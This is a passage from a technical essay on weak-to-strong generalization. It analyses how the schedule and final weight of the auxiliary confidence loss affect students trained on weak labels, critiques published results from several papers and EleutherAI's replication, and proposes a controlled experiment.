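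Some of the practical lessons carry over. Ramps should be compared under the same learning-rate schedule, which wasn't possible with Laine and Aila's runs. The two-output design would also be easy to try. One output could learn from the weak labels and the other from the mixed target, with a mild penalty on the difference between them. The student could then learn the task from its supervisor at full strength without training the same output on every early self-label.

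French and colleagues used confidence to select a model without labels, keeping the one from the epoch in which the largest share of images passed the threshold. In weak-to-strong training, this would avoid choosing a stopping point by agreement with the supervisor. But a rising α pushes the student towards certainty whether or not it is right, so the share that passes could keep increasing after accuracy has peaked.

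## How much weight the student's own labels should end with

Under the published schedule, the weight α stops rising a fifth of the way through training. The student makes the rest of its updates at the final weight, and with a cosine learning rate those updates account for about 61% of the summed learning rate. Researchers have used final weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.75. In the one-example model used to derive the critical weight, a student trained at 0.2 switches to its supervisor's label in most cases where the two disagree, but at 0.75 it can always keep its own.

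### Where predictions settle at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.75

The table shows the value to which the student's probability for its current answer converges. As before, $q$ is the weak label's probability for that answer.

| Weak label for the student's answer, q | Final weight 0.2 | Final weight 0.5 | Final weight 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives way, falls to 0 | 0.50, on the threshold | 0.75 |
| 0.05 | Gives way, falls to 0.04 | 0.525 | 0.76 |
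| 0.2 | Gives way, falls to 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 0.8 (supervisor agrees) | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

At a weight of 0.2, the student can keep an answer that differs from the supervisor's only if the weak label gives that answer a probability above 0.375, which means the supervisor is less than 62.5% sure of its own answer. A good supervisor produces few such labels. If it is well calibrated and right 95% of the time, its confidence is on average 5 points short of certainty. Each label that lets the student keep a different answer is at least 37.5 points short, so at most 13% of the labels can be of this kind.

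At a final weight of 0.5, nearly every disagreement can survive, but some only barely. A prediction at 0.525 is so close to the threshold that a small push from related examples could flip it. Raising the final weight to 0.75 adds almost no new disagreements but makes existing ones much harder to reverse, including the student's mistakes as well as its corrections. With $q=0.2$, other examples would have to lower the student's logit by 0.41 to change its answer at a weight of 0.5, and by 1.39 at 0.75.

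A higher weight also shrinks the differences in the supervisor's confidence across answers on which the two models agree. Suppose the supervisor gives one such answer 0.6 and another 0.95. At a final weight of 0.2, the targets are 0.68 and 0.96, so the first target still reflects the supervisor's doubt. At 0.75, they are 0.90 and 0.99.

The meaning of α varies between papers. *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) adds the self-label loss to the full weak-label loss instead of mixing the two. Apart from the overall size of the loss, an added loss of strength $\lambda$ corresponds to a mixing weight of $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. A strength of 1 therefore gives a final weight of 0.5, and a strength of 3 gives 0.75.

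### The case for a high weight

A student that imitates its supervisor perfectly can't outperform it. More generally, Yao and colleagues prove that, for a family of losses that includes ordinary cross-entropy, the gap between the student's error and the supervisor's is at most proportional to the square root of the disagreement between them. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues argue that the strong model overfits to wrong labels because of its own ability to fit data. If that's right, larger students need more protection. But the bound of Yao and colleagues applies in both directions, so disagreement also leaves room for the student to be worse than its supervisor.

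The best argument for a final weight above 0.5 is the pull of wrong labels late in training. In the earlier example of an 85% accurate supervisor and a student that puts 95% on the true answer, the total pulls of wrong and correct labels balance at α = 0.67. If the supervisor is right only 70% of the time, they balance at 0.83. So a student much better than its supervisor could use a final weight well above 0.5, and the weight should be higher the worse the supervisor is. Burns and colleagues used 0.75 only for their largest students, which fits this argument.

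There is also a theoretical argument, which concerns the student's confidence. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, prove an upper bound on the student's error. Write $g$ for the true label, $f_w$ for the supervisor's prediction and $f$ for the student's, each as a list of probabilities over the possible answers. Let $C(a,b)=-\sum_i a_i\log b_i$ be cross-entropy with the target first. Then

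$$\mathbb{E}[C(g,f)]\le\mathbb{E}[C(g,f_w)]-\mathbb{E}[C(f,f_w)]+\mathbb{E}[H(f)]+\epsilon_1$$

The averages are over test examples and the randomness in training both models. The left side is the student's error, and $C(g,f_w)$ is the supervisor's error. $C(f,f_w)$ is the *reverse cross-entropy*, which treats the student's prediction as the target for the supervisor's. It is large when the student gives high probability to answers to which the supervisor gives low probability. $H(f)=-\sum_i f_i\log f_i$ is the entropy of the student's prediction, and $\epsilon_1$ is a residual.

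Lower entropy makes the right side smaller if nothing else changes. Xu and colleagues conclude that confident students are more likely to outperform their supervisors, and they cite the confidence loss as a method that encourages confidence. A higher final weight produces more confident predictions, so the theorem seems to support using one.

### Does lower entropy justify a higher weight?

The inequality looks different once its two middle terms are combined. $C(f,f_w)-H(f)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the supervisor's prediction to the student's, a standard measure of how far apart two predictions are. The bound therefore amounts to "supervisor's error, minus disagreement, plus residual". Neither the disagreement nor the entropy depends on who is right, so the residual has to account for that. For cross-entropy it is

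$$\epsilon_1=\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert g-f\rVert^2}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big\lVert\log f-\mathbb{E}[\log f_w\mid f]\big\rVert^2}$$

The left factor is the student's distance from the truth, and the right factor is its distance, in log-probabilities, from the average of the supervisors that could have produced that student.

Suppose every example has a weak label of 0.2, retraining the supervisor would give the same label, and the student has settled at 0.8, as it would at α = 0.75. The table gives the bound when the true answer is "yes" and when it is "no".

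| | True answer "yes" | True answer "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's error | 1.61 | 0.22 |
| Disagreement | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Student's entropy | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Residual | 0.55 | 2.22 |
| Upper bound on student's error | 1.33 | 1.61 |
| Student's actual error | 0.22 | 1.61 |

If the student becomes more confident and predicts 0.99, its entropy falls from 0.50 to 0.06 in both columns. The bound falls from 1.33 to 0.14 if the true answer is "yes", but rises from 1.61 to 5.21 if it is "no", because the residual grows much faster than the entropy falls. Nobody can compute the residual without true labels, so an experimenter can't tell from low entropy alone which column a student is in.

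The condition under which the residual disappears doesn't favour a high weight either. The residual disappears when the student matches the average of the supervisors that could have produced it, and the student gains by averaging out random differences between them. If every retrained supervisor would make the same mistake, so does the average, and the student has to move away from the average to correct it, which weakens the guarantee. Xu and colleagues prove that large students approach the average in a regression example with squared loss, but say that a formal proof for cross-entropy is difficult.

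Entropy can also fall without self-labels. If the student trains on reverse cross-entropy, its loss on each example is linear in its prediction, so the loss is lowest when the student is completely confident in whichever answer the supervisor prefers. For example, a weak label of 0.6 pulls the prediction to 1. The student's predictions then have almost no entropy, and it has no lasting disagreements with the supervisor.

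Xu and colleagues compared reverse cross-entropy with ordinary cross-entropy on two preference datasets, using six pairs of GPT-2 and Qwen models for each. On HH-RLHF, which they used to train for helpfulness, students were right only about two thirds of the time, and reverse cross-entropy was better for all six pairs, by 0.2 to 1.4 points. On CAI-Harmless, where accuracy was between 93% and 97%, it was worse for five of the six. Sharper predictions seem to help when the weak labels are uncertain, even if the student never overrules them. So a confident student's good performance isn't necessarily due to its self-labels.

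### The case for a low weight

*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* used a weight of 0.2 because the self-labels were noisy in small batches. The paper is mainly about reverse losses, which did better than the ordinary ones in most of the settings it tested.

The noise is considerable at the batch size of 16 used in the preference experiments of Xu and colleagues, which draw on that paper's set-up. Even a perfect ranking produces about 10% wrong self-labels at that size. This error shrinks with the square root of the batch size, so halving it takes a batch four times as large.

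A low final weight limits the harm from a wrong self-label. Suppose the true answer is "yes", the weak label is 0.8, and an unlucky batch gives the example a self-label of 0. The target is 0.64 at α = 0.2, 0.40 at 0.5 and 0.20 at 0.75, so the wrong self-label reverses the target for that update at the two higher weights but not at 0.2. Examples in the middle of the ranking are affected most. If such an example gets each self-label half the time, its target changes by 0.2 whenever the self-label flips at the lowest weight, and by 0.75 at the highest.

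Still, lowering α leaves the error in the threshold and weakens reliable self-labels as much as noisy ones. At 0.2, it also prevents the student from overruling any reasonably confident supervisor. One could instead set the threshold from the predictions in the last eight batches of 16. With 128 examples, the error for a perfect ranking would fall to about 3.5%, provided that the predictions don't shift much across those batches. A small batch is a good reason to use 0.2 with the original threshold, but it is little evidence of how far to trust the student.

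A more general argument for a low weight starts from the student's accuracy. By the earlier odds calculation, a student with accuracy $a$ and independent errors is the better bet in a dispute only when $q$ is above $1-a$. The final weight that lets it win those disputes and no others is the critical weight at $q=1-a$:

$$\alpha_{\max}=1-\frac{1}{2a}$$

This gives a weight of 0.29 for a student that is right 70% of the time, 0.375 at 80% and 0.44 at 90%. The weight reaches 0.5 only for a student that is never wrong, so by this standard 0.5 is high and 0.75 is never justified.

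The formula ignores two things that favour a higher weight: the pull of wrong labels late in training, and the margin that disagreements need against pushes from other examples. It also assumes that the student's errors are independent of the supervisor's, which matters a great deal. Suppose a supervisor is right on 70 of 100 items, a student is right on 80, and the supervisor also gets all 20 of the student's errors wrong. They disagree on 10 items and the student is right on all of them, so even a weight of 0.75 would lock in no new mistakes. The choice between a low and a high weight therefore depends less on the student's accuracy than on how often it is right *when it disagrees*, which is hard to measure without true labels.

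### One weight on different tasks

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* describes α as fixed and "usually 0.5". Its implementation builds on OpenAI's code with the default settings, so unless someone edited the loss, α was near zero for the first tenth of training and then jumped to 0.5. The student was Qwen-14B, trained on labels from two supervisors for three tasks: SciQ, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and CosmosQA (commonsense reading comprehension). The table gives accuracies in percent, sorted by how far the student beat its supervisor with plain training.

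| Task and supervisor | Supervisor | Student, plain training | Student, confidence loss | Change from the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ, GPT-2 | 64.7 | 77.9 | 82.2 | +4.3 |
| CosmosQA, GPT-2 | 67.2 | 72.0 | 73.4 | +1.4 |
| SciQ, Qwen-1.8B | 83.8 | 88.1 | 89.5 | +1.4 |
| CosmosQA, Qwen-1.8B | 79.1 | 81.4 | 81.3 | 0.0 |
| BoolQ, Qwen-1.8B | 78.9 | 80.9 | 82.5 | +1.7 |
| BoolQ, GPT-2 | 64.9 | 65.9 | 62.2 | −3.7 |

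The loss helped most where the student was already well ahead of its supervisor and did harm where it was barely ahead. The student was the same pretrained model on SciQ and BoolQ, and its GPT-2 supervisors were about equally accurate. On SciQ the loss raised PGR from 46% to 61%, but on BoolQ it lowered PGR from 4% to −11%, leaving the student worse than its supervisor. Six results are too few to establish a rule, and BoolQ with the Qwen supervisor doesn't fit the pattern well. Still, the results suggest that a final weight chosen on one task may be wrong for another, even with the same student.

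The paper's own method lets the weight differ between examples. It trains the student to predict whether it knows the answer to a question, using true labels from ARC, another set of science questions. If the predicted probability that it knows the answer is above 0.8, the student's own label replaces the weak label, which amounts to α = 1. Otherwise the student trains on a weak label, adjusted towards the labels of similar examples. With the GPT-2 supervisor, this method reached 68.6% accuracy on BoolQ, compared with 62.2% for the confidence loss.

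The adjustment isn't the main reason for the improvement. Without it, the method still recovered 67%, 38% and 38% of the gap on SciQ, BoolQ and CosmosQA with the Qwen supervisor, compared with 59%, 33% and 21% for the confidence loss. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the confidence loss uses no true labels. But it shows that giving the student's own labels full weight can work if something other than the student's raw confidence determines where to do so.

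Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*, increase the weight linearly to a preset maximum. They compare training with and without the loss, so their results are evidence about whether self-labels help, but not about which maximum is best. On SciQ, the loss raised a Qwen-7B student's PGR with each of three supervisors, from a range of 0.42–0.56 to 0.54–0.65.

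The auxiliary confidence loss gave worse results when the student had to write its answer. The task was slot filling, in which a model extracts details such as a time or a place from a request to a home assistant. When the supervisors' answers came without confidence scores, the loss lowered the student's score in all six settings. With one supervisor, the score fell from 0.634 to 0.569, where 1 is perfect. When the answers included confidence scores, the results were mixed, and with that same supervisor the loss raised the score from 0.593 to 0.703.

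Cui and colleagues attribute the failure to the missing confidence scores. The critical weight suggests why the scores might matter. Without a score, the supervisor's label counts as certain, so $q$ is 0, and the student can't keep a different answer at any final weight up to 0.5. With scores, a moderate weight can override the supervisor's low-confidence words and keep the rest.

Fixed weights have a longer history in work on noisy labels, where Reed and colleagues used them throughout training. According to *Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction*, their soft version gave the model's own prediction a weight of only 0.05. That isn't a precedent for a low α, because at any weight below 1 on a soft prediction, the loss still pulls the model toward the label. *L2B* (2022) found that this older loss was sensitive to its weight, and that two nearby settings, 0.6 and 0.8, behaved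 differently at different noise levels. *L2B* addresses this by using a small validation set to guide training, which a weak-to-strong experiment can't do if it allows no true labels.

### Lowering the weight late in training

The published schedule and the one used by Cui and colleagues never reduce α once it has risen. One advantage of a late reduction, in the one-example model, is that it would first release the disagreements in which a calibrated supervisor is most likely to be right. Lowering α from 0.5 to 0.3, for example, would release those in which the weak label gives the student's answer a probability below 0.29. The student would keep its own answers where the weak label is less certain.

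The main argument against lowering α late in training is that it strengthens the pull of the supervisor's wrong labels. With the 85% accurate supervisor, lowering α from 0.5 to 0.3 would raise their total pull from 1.6 to 2.3 times that of the correct labels. Where the gap between the models is large, this could bring back the copying of supervisor errors that the loss is meant to prevent.

Reducing the weight from 0.75 to 0.5 would be safer, because it would make the student less certain but leave nearly every disagreement in place. That might improve calibration, but it would do little for accuracy unless training updates from other examples then corrected some of the student's mistakes.

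An experiment on late reductions in α would also have to start them around the midpoint of training, or keep the learning rate constant. With the cosine schedule in OpenAI's code, the last 20% of updates account for only 1.3% of the summed learning rate, so lowering α there would change very little. The second half of training accounts for 18%.

The appendix of Xu and colleagues, read literally, says that the self-label weight falls during training. Their formula weights the weak label by β and the self-label by 1 − β, and they say that β rises from 0 to a maximum of 0.5 or 0.75. The student would then start with all the weight on its own labels, which come from a randomly initialised output layer, and end with 0.5 or 0.25 on them. This is probably a notation error, since they say they follow Burns and colleagues, whose schedule raises the self-label weight.

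## How far reported gains depend on the schedule

The direct way to test whether a warm-up matters is to train the same student on the same weak labels under several schedules and compare the results. No published experiment reports this full comparison. Burns and colleagues used one final weight for their largest students and another for the rest. Xu and colleagues ran six schedules but published only the best result for each pair of models. EleutherAI tested the loss independently, but at a single weight.

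### Student size and final weight in the 2023 experiments

In their paper and its appendices, Burns and colleagues report no run that changes only the delay, ramp length, shape or final weight. They did test other parts of the loss, including the balanced threshold. They also tried a *product* target, which multiplies the student's and supervisor's probabilities for each answer and rescales the results to add up to 1. If "yes" has a probability of 0.2 from the supervisor and 0.7 from the student, the products are 0.14 for "yes" and 0.24 for "no", so the target for "yes" is 0.14/0.38, or about 0.37.

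The product target needs no mixing weight and therefore no ramp. It beat plain training on two language tasks but did poorly compared with the confidence loss. A possible reason is that, in the one-example model, the product target is always below the student's current prediction when the supervisor favours "no", so no disagreement can last. Burns and colleagues caution that they didn't tune all their alternatives optimally.

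"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" recommends, in an appendix, checking how sensitive results are to the experimental set-up. The paper's own sensitivity checks vary the supervisor's errors but not the schedule.

The larger difficulty is that student size and final weight changed together. Their experiments fill only two of the four cells needed to separate them:

| | Final weight 0.5 | Final weight 0.75 |
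|---|---|---|
| Smaller students | Slightly worse than plain training | Not reported |
| Largest students | Not reported | Much better than plain training |

The largest students might have gained almost as much at 0.5. The smaller ones might have done better at 0.75, or much worse. In the one-example model, nearly every disagreement already survives at a weight of 0.5, so size probably explains most of the contrast. The Qwen-14B results in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* also suggest this, because with the same student and final weight, whether the loss helped or hurt depended largely on the student's lead over its supervisor. It is still unclear how much the extra 0.25 of weight contributed for GPT-4.

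Filling in the empty cells would not quite isolate the effect of the final weight, because a higher final weight also makes α rise faster over the same ramp length. Comparing a 20% ramp to 0.5 with a 30% ramp to 0.75 would test the final weight alone, since the two schedules are identical for the first 20% of training and differ only afterwards.

### What held-out models and datasets protect against

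Burns and colleagues tuned their methods only on smaller models and on eight of the 22 language datasets. They say in a footnote that they compared students with the true labels "many times" while developing the methods, but held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks throughout. Tuning on eight datasets would leave 14 held out, nearly two thirds of the total, so they may have looked at a few more datasets during development without tuning on them.

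This protocol makes it unlikely that the main result depends on a lucky choice of settings. A schedule that suited the eight datasets by chance would probably not suit the other 14, or a much larger model. The improvement for GPT-4 is also far too large to come from picking the best of a few similar settings.

However, a good result on held-out data doesn't show how much worse another schedule would have been. GPT-4 might have done equally well with a constant α, or with the nearly instantaneous increase in α in the code that Burns and colleagues released. Someone who reproduces the experiment with a different schedule and gets a smaller gain can't tell whether the schedule caused the difference.

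The team also doesn't explain how it chose 0.75 as GPT-4's final weight. If GPT-4 wasn't used in the tuning, the most likely explanation is that "the largest student models" included some just below GPT-4 in size, that 0.75 worked better for those, and that the team then applied it to GPT-4. In that case the GPT-4 result is a fair test of the choice, but it isn't if the team chose 0.75 after seeing GPT-4's results.

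### Six schedules and one published score

Xu and colleagues varied the schedule when they compared the confidence loss with other losses. They tested final weights of 0.5 and 0.75, each with linear ramps over 20%, 50% and 100% of training. They fine-tuned all the parameters of models ranging from GPT-2 to Qwen-14B, and report using at least three random seeds.

On their two preference datasets, each student trained for 250 updates, making one pass through 4,000 examples in batches of 16. The last column below shows when, according to the critical weight, a student could first keep an answer that the weak label gives a probability of 0.2.

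| Final weight | Ramp | Average α over the run | Disagreement can hold from about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 20% | 0.675 | update 25 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 0.45 | update 38 |
| 0.75 | 50% | 0.56 | update 63 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.375 | update 94 |
| 0.75 | 100% | 0.375 | update 125 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.25 | update 188 |

The student can keep its own prediction against a conflicting weak label only once α reaches a critical weight. Across these schedules, that point ranges from the first tenth of training to the last quarter. Two schedules have the same average α but reach the critical weight at different times. Comparing their results would have helped separate the effect of timing from the effect of the total weight on the student's own predictions, but Xu and colleagues report only the best result from the six settings.

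The table compares that best outcome with plain training, in percentage points of test accuracy. CAI-Harmless and HH-RLHF are the preference datasets, and Amazon Polarity consists of product reviews.

| Dataset | Pairs of models | Pairs in which the loss helped | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI-Harmless | 6 | 1 | −0.08 |
| HH-RLHF | 6 | 6 | +0.60 |
| Amazon Polarity | 3 | 3 | +0.47 |
| ImageNet | 2 | 1 | +0.69 |
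| All | 17 | 11 | +0.35 |

The main comparison consists of 12 preference pairs. The confidence loss helped in seven of them, and the average gain across all 12 was 0.26 points. Nearly all of that gain came from the two pairs in which Qwen-14B was trained on HH-RLHF, which improved by 1.70 and 1.30 points. The average change for the other ten pairs was 0.01 points.

The baseline for the 1.70-point gain also looks suspiciously low. With plain training and Qwen-1.8B as the supervisor, Qwen-14B reached 66.03%, while the smaller Qwen-7B reached 68.45%. The confidence loss raised Qwen-14B only to 67.73%. The loss may have corrected a weakness of plain training, or the plain run may have gone badly.

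Repeated runs would normally settle this, but the Qwen figures are more likely to be single runs, medians or best runs than averages. With 4,000 test questions, the accuracy of one run has to be a multiple of 0.025 percentage points. An average of three runs, rounded to two decimals, would look like such a multiple only about half the time. All 30 Qwen figures in the main comparison fit the pattern, and the odds against that would be about a billion to one if they were three-run averages. Only 17 of the 30 GPT-2 figures fit, so those do look like averages.

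The Amazon Polarity test used 1,000 questions, so gains of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5 points mean only three, six and five more correct answers.

The gaps in these pairs are all smaller than the one between GPT-2 and GPT-4. Qwen-14B has about eight times as many parameters as Qwen-1.8B. The small average gain is therefore consistent with the 2023 finding that the loss does little for small gaps, and it can't show how sensitive the loss is to its schedule when the gap is large.

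### The advantage of choosing the best of six

Even if all six schedules were equally good, the best of six scores would tend to be too high. Write each score as the shared true accuracy $\mu$ plus independent, normally distributed noise $\varepsilon_i$ with standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected value of the best score is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{i\le 6}(\mu+\varepsilon_i)\Big]=\mu+1.27\,\sigma$$

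The 1.27 is the average value of the largest of six random draws from a standard normal distribution. Plain training has no schedule to choose, so its score doesn't get this increase.

The number of test questions gives a rough value for $\sigma$. Suppose two equally accurate students give different answers to 5% of 4,000 yes-or-no questions. Exactly one of them is right on each of those 200 questions, so the difference in their scores has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{200}$, about 14 questions or 0.35 points, which corresponds to a $\sigma$ of 0.25 points for each student. The best of six would then score 0.32 points too high on average, more than the 0.26 points by which the loss beat plain training.

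The real excess may be smaller, because the GPT-2 scores seem to be averages of several runs, which reduces the noise, and because any error shared by all six runs doesn't affect which one scores highest. Differences between random seeds would increase the excess. Still, an average gain of a quarter of a point is about what one would expect from choosing the highest-scoring of six equivalent schedules.

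Xu and colleagues probably chose the schedule by test accuracy, since they describe separate sets of examples for training the supervisor, training the student and testing, but no validation set. Choosing the schedule on one set of examples and reporting its accuracy on another would have removed the bonus. The bonus grows slowly with the number of settings, to about 2.5σ for 100 and 3.2σ for 1,000, so using separate sets matters more when AI agents search through hundreds of variants.

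Choosing the best schedule after seeing the results favors the auxiliary loss, so the cases where it did worse than plain training are more informative than the cases where it did better. On CAI-Harmless, the best of six schedules did worse than plain training in five of six pairs. A schedule picked in advance would probably have done even worse.

The other losses in the comparison had some of the same advantage. Xu and colleagues proposed a loss that uses reverse cross-entropy for the examples the supervisor is least certain about and ordinary cross-entropy for the rest. They chose the best of four settings for it, which adds about 1.03σ to its expected score. Their loss beat the confidence loss in 11 of the 12 preference pairs, by 0.41 points on average, so the number of settings doesn't explain its lead.

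They also write that the confidence loss "requires careful hyperparameter tuning for the warm-up phase". This is useful evidence because they varied the ramp, but without the other five scores, readers can't tell whether a poor choice lowers the score by a tenth of a point or ten points. If all six schedules were equally good, the gap between the best and worst scores should average about 2.5σ, or 0.63 points with the value of σ above. A much wider gap would be good evidence that the schedule matters.

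The published scores also don't show whether the printed formula, which gives the rising weight to the weak label, is a notation error. A student trained with that formula could recover from its early self-labels and score close to a plainly trained student, as most of the published results do.

### EleutherAI's replication

EleutherAI used Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B. The team gave the self-labels a weight of 0.5 and did not report a warm-up. They trained the students for up to three epochs, with early stopping based on how well the students predicted held-out weak labels. They scored the students by the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen "yes" example above a randomly chosen "no" example. They set aside four of the 25 datasets, on which every model was nearly perfect.

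The confidence loss did better than plain training on 16 of the remaining 21. A fair coin lands heads that often only 1.3% of the time, so the count looks convincing. But when EleutherAI took the size of the differences into account, the evidence was weaker. A paired *t*-test, which asks whether the average difference is above zero, gave *p* = 0.135. A Wilcoxon test, which uses the ranks of the differences, gave *p* = 0.079. (Both tests were one-sided, meaning that they looked only for an improvement.)

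The contrast between the count and the Wilcoxon test suggests that the loss often produced small improvements and less often caused larger declines. If it did worse on all five of the other datasets, a *p*-value of 0.079 implies that those five changes had an average rank of about 15 out of 21 by size, while the 16 improvements had an average rank of about 10. An unsuitable schedule could produce this pattern by locking in mistakes on a few tasks. A good schedule could also produce it if the student has little advantage over its supervisor on those tasks. Results from a single weight are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

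Based on the 2023 results, the loss should have only a small effect in EleutherAI's replication. EleutherAI estimated where its models would fall on the 2023 curves by assuming that GPT-4 has about two trillion parameters and that training compute grows with the square of model size. On those assumptions, Llama 3 8B used about 256 times as much compute as its supervisor, and the loss had little effect in that part of the curves. The replication therefore neither supports nor contradicts the large gain for GPT-4.

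The same team also tested relying on the student's own predictions much later. After training a student, they used it to relabel its training set, trained a fresh copy of Llama on the new labels, and repeated the process once. The first student thus learns the task before its labels are given any extra weight, and the next copy trains on those labels alone. They hoped the fresh copy would do at least as well as the first student even if it imitated the labels perfectly, and better if it failed to learn some of the remaining errors.

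Two rounds of relabelling brought no consistent improvement. Waiting until the end of training evidently isn't enough to make a student's labels useful to the next student, perhaps because by then the labels repeat errors the student learned from its supervisor. The test is limited evidence about α, because the relabelled targets stay fixed throughout each new run, whereas the confidence loss updates its self-labels at every step.

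EleutherAI also tried leaving out examples on which the student was already confident. This keeps the weak labels from changing the student's confident answers without reinforcing those answers, but it wasn't convincingly better than plain training either. The team suggests that plain training may already bring out nearly everything the model knows about these tasks. If that is right, no schedule could add much at this scale. They note that larger models may behave differently.

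### Choosing a schedule without the answers

Researchers can compare schedules in these experiments because they have true labels. In the situation the experiments represent, people can't reliably check a model's answers, so they couldn't run six schedules and reliably tell which one produced the most accurate student. Burns and colleagues likewise say that early stopping based on true labels isn't a valid method.

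Weak labels are a poor replacement. Suppose a supervisor is right on 70 of 100 held-out questions, and two schedules produce these students:

| | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Right where the supervisor is right | 65 of 70 | 65 of 70 |
| Right where the supervisor is wrong | 10 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Total right | 75 | 85 |
| Agreement with the supervisor | 85 | 75 |

Choosing by agreement with the supervisor would select student A, which is ten points less accurate. The two students are equally accurate where the supervisor is right, and A agrees more often only because it copies ten more of the supervisor's mistakes. A search over schedules by this rule would tend to favour a low α or a late rise, the settings that leave the student closest to plain imitation.

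One could instead tune the schedule on tasks where people have reliable answers, then keep it fixed for harder tasks. The 2023 protocol resembles this, since the team tuned on some datasets and smaller models and tested on others, which is a more realistic test than choosing the best schedule separately for each pair. But this approach works only if a schedule that suits the easier tasks also suits the harder ones, and the confidence loss had opposite effects on SciQ and BoolQ with the same student and similar supervisors.

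EleutherAI concludes from the variation between datasets that verifying whether a model has generalised as intended takes a "validation set" whose answers are more reliable than ordinary human supervision. Even a small one would help in choosing a schedule. With 200 such answers on questions where two candidate students disagree, a student that is right on 60% of them would be ahead by about 2.8 standard errors. Experts would need to answer only the questions where the students disagree, since the others can't show which student is better.

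### An experiment that could separate the effects

A decisive experiment would vary timing, final weight and student size independently. It needs one small supervisor and two students from the same model family, one much larger than the other. In a pilot, at least the larger student should gain several points from the confidence loss, because supervisor-student pairs that gain only a third of a point from the whole loss would test its schedule poorly. Burns and colleagues found that linear probes trained much faster than full models and showed similar trends, so probes would be a quick way to choose the pairs.

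Each student would train under nine schedules:

| Schedule | Final weight 0.5 | Final weight 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, with the same average α as the 20% ramp | 0.45 throughout | 0.675 throughout |
| Linear ramp over 20% of training | Yes | Yes |
| Linear ramp over 30% | Yes | Yes |
| Linear ramp over 100% | Yes | Yes |
| Plain training, α = 0 | One run serves both columns | |

Comparing the constant schedule with the 20% ramp tests the effect of the warm-up, because both give the self-labels the same total weight, but the constant schedule applies its full weight from the start. Comparing a ramp to 0.5 over the first 20% of training with a ramp to 0.75 over the first 30% tests the effect of the final weight, because the two schedules are identical for the first fifth of training. Running both comparisons on both students would fill the gaps in the 2023 results.

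Several other settings should stay fixed across schedules. The learning rate should be constant, so that equal fractions of training get equal shares of the total learning rate. Early stopping should be off, and saved checkpoints can be used to check whether a student's performance peaked and then declined. Every schedule should set α to zero for the first update, because an output layer that starts at zero gives tied predictions then. The loss on the weak labels should remain ordinary cross-entropy, although Yao and colleagues report promising results from combining the confidence loss with alternatives to cross-entropy.

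Within each dataset and seed, all nine runs should use the same weak labels, initial weights and order of examples. The researchers can then compare schedules run by run, which removes much of the noise. With $D$ datasets and $K$ seeds per dataset, the smallest average difference that the experiment would detect four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, is about

$$\delta\approx 2.8\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{D}+\frac{s^2}{DK}}$$

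Here $\tau$ is how much the true effect of the schedule varies between datasets, and $s$ is how much the measured difference varies between seeds. Nobody has published either number for schedules. For the loss as a whole, the gains reported by Xu and colleagues have a standard deviation of 0.6 points across pairs, and the six Qwen-14B results in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* have one of 2.6. Taking both $\tau$ and $s$ to be one point gives:

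| Datasets | Seeds per dataset | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 1.1 points |
| 8 | 10 | 1.0 points |
| 22 | 3 | 0.7 points |
| 22 | 10 | 0.6 points |

Adding datasets helps much more than adding seeds. With 22 datasets and three seeds, the full design takes 1,188 short student runs. If the ceiling is ten points above the supervisor, this design could detect a change in PGR of about 0.07. Showing that the final weight matters more for one student than the other would require a larger difference between the two effects, about one point of accuracy.

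At about 20 points in each run, the researchers should record α, the threshold, and the student's prediction and self-label for a fixed sample of training examples, because final accuracy alone wouldn't show why one schedule beat another. They would compare the predictions and self-labels with the weak and true labels only after training. For each example where the student and the weak label disagreed, they could then see when α passed the critical weight, which of the two was right at that moment, and whether the student kept its answer to the end.

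Those records would test the lock-in account. If it is right, the student's disagreements with uncertain weak labels should stabilize first, and a schedule should help most if the student is right in most disagreements when they stabilize. If self-labels keep flipping long after α has passed the critical weight, shared parameters matter more than the one-example model allows. If a constant α performs as well as the ramp and locks in just as few mistakes, the student didn't need the warm-up.

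The researchers should name their main comparisons before training and publish the scores of all nine schedules. If they recommend one, they should choose it using half of the datasets and report its scores on the other half.
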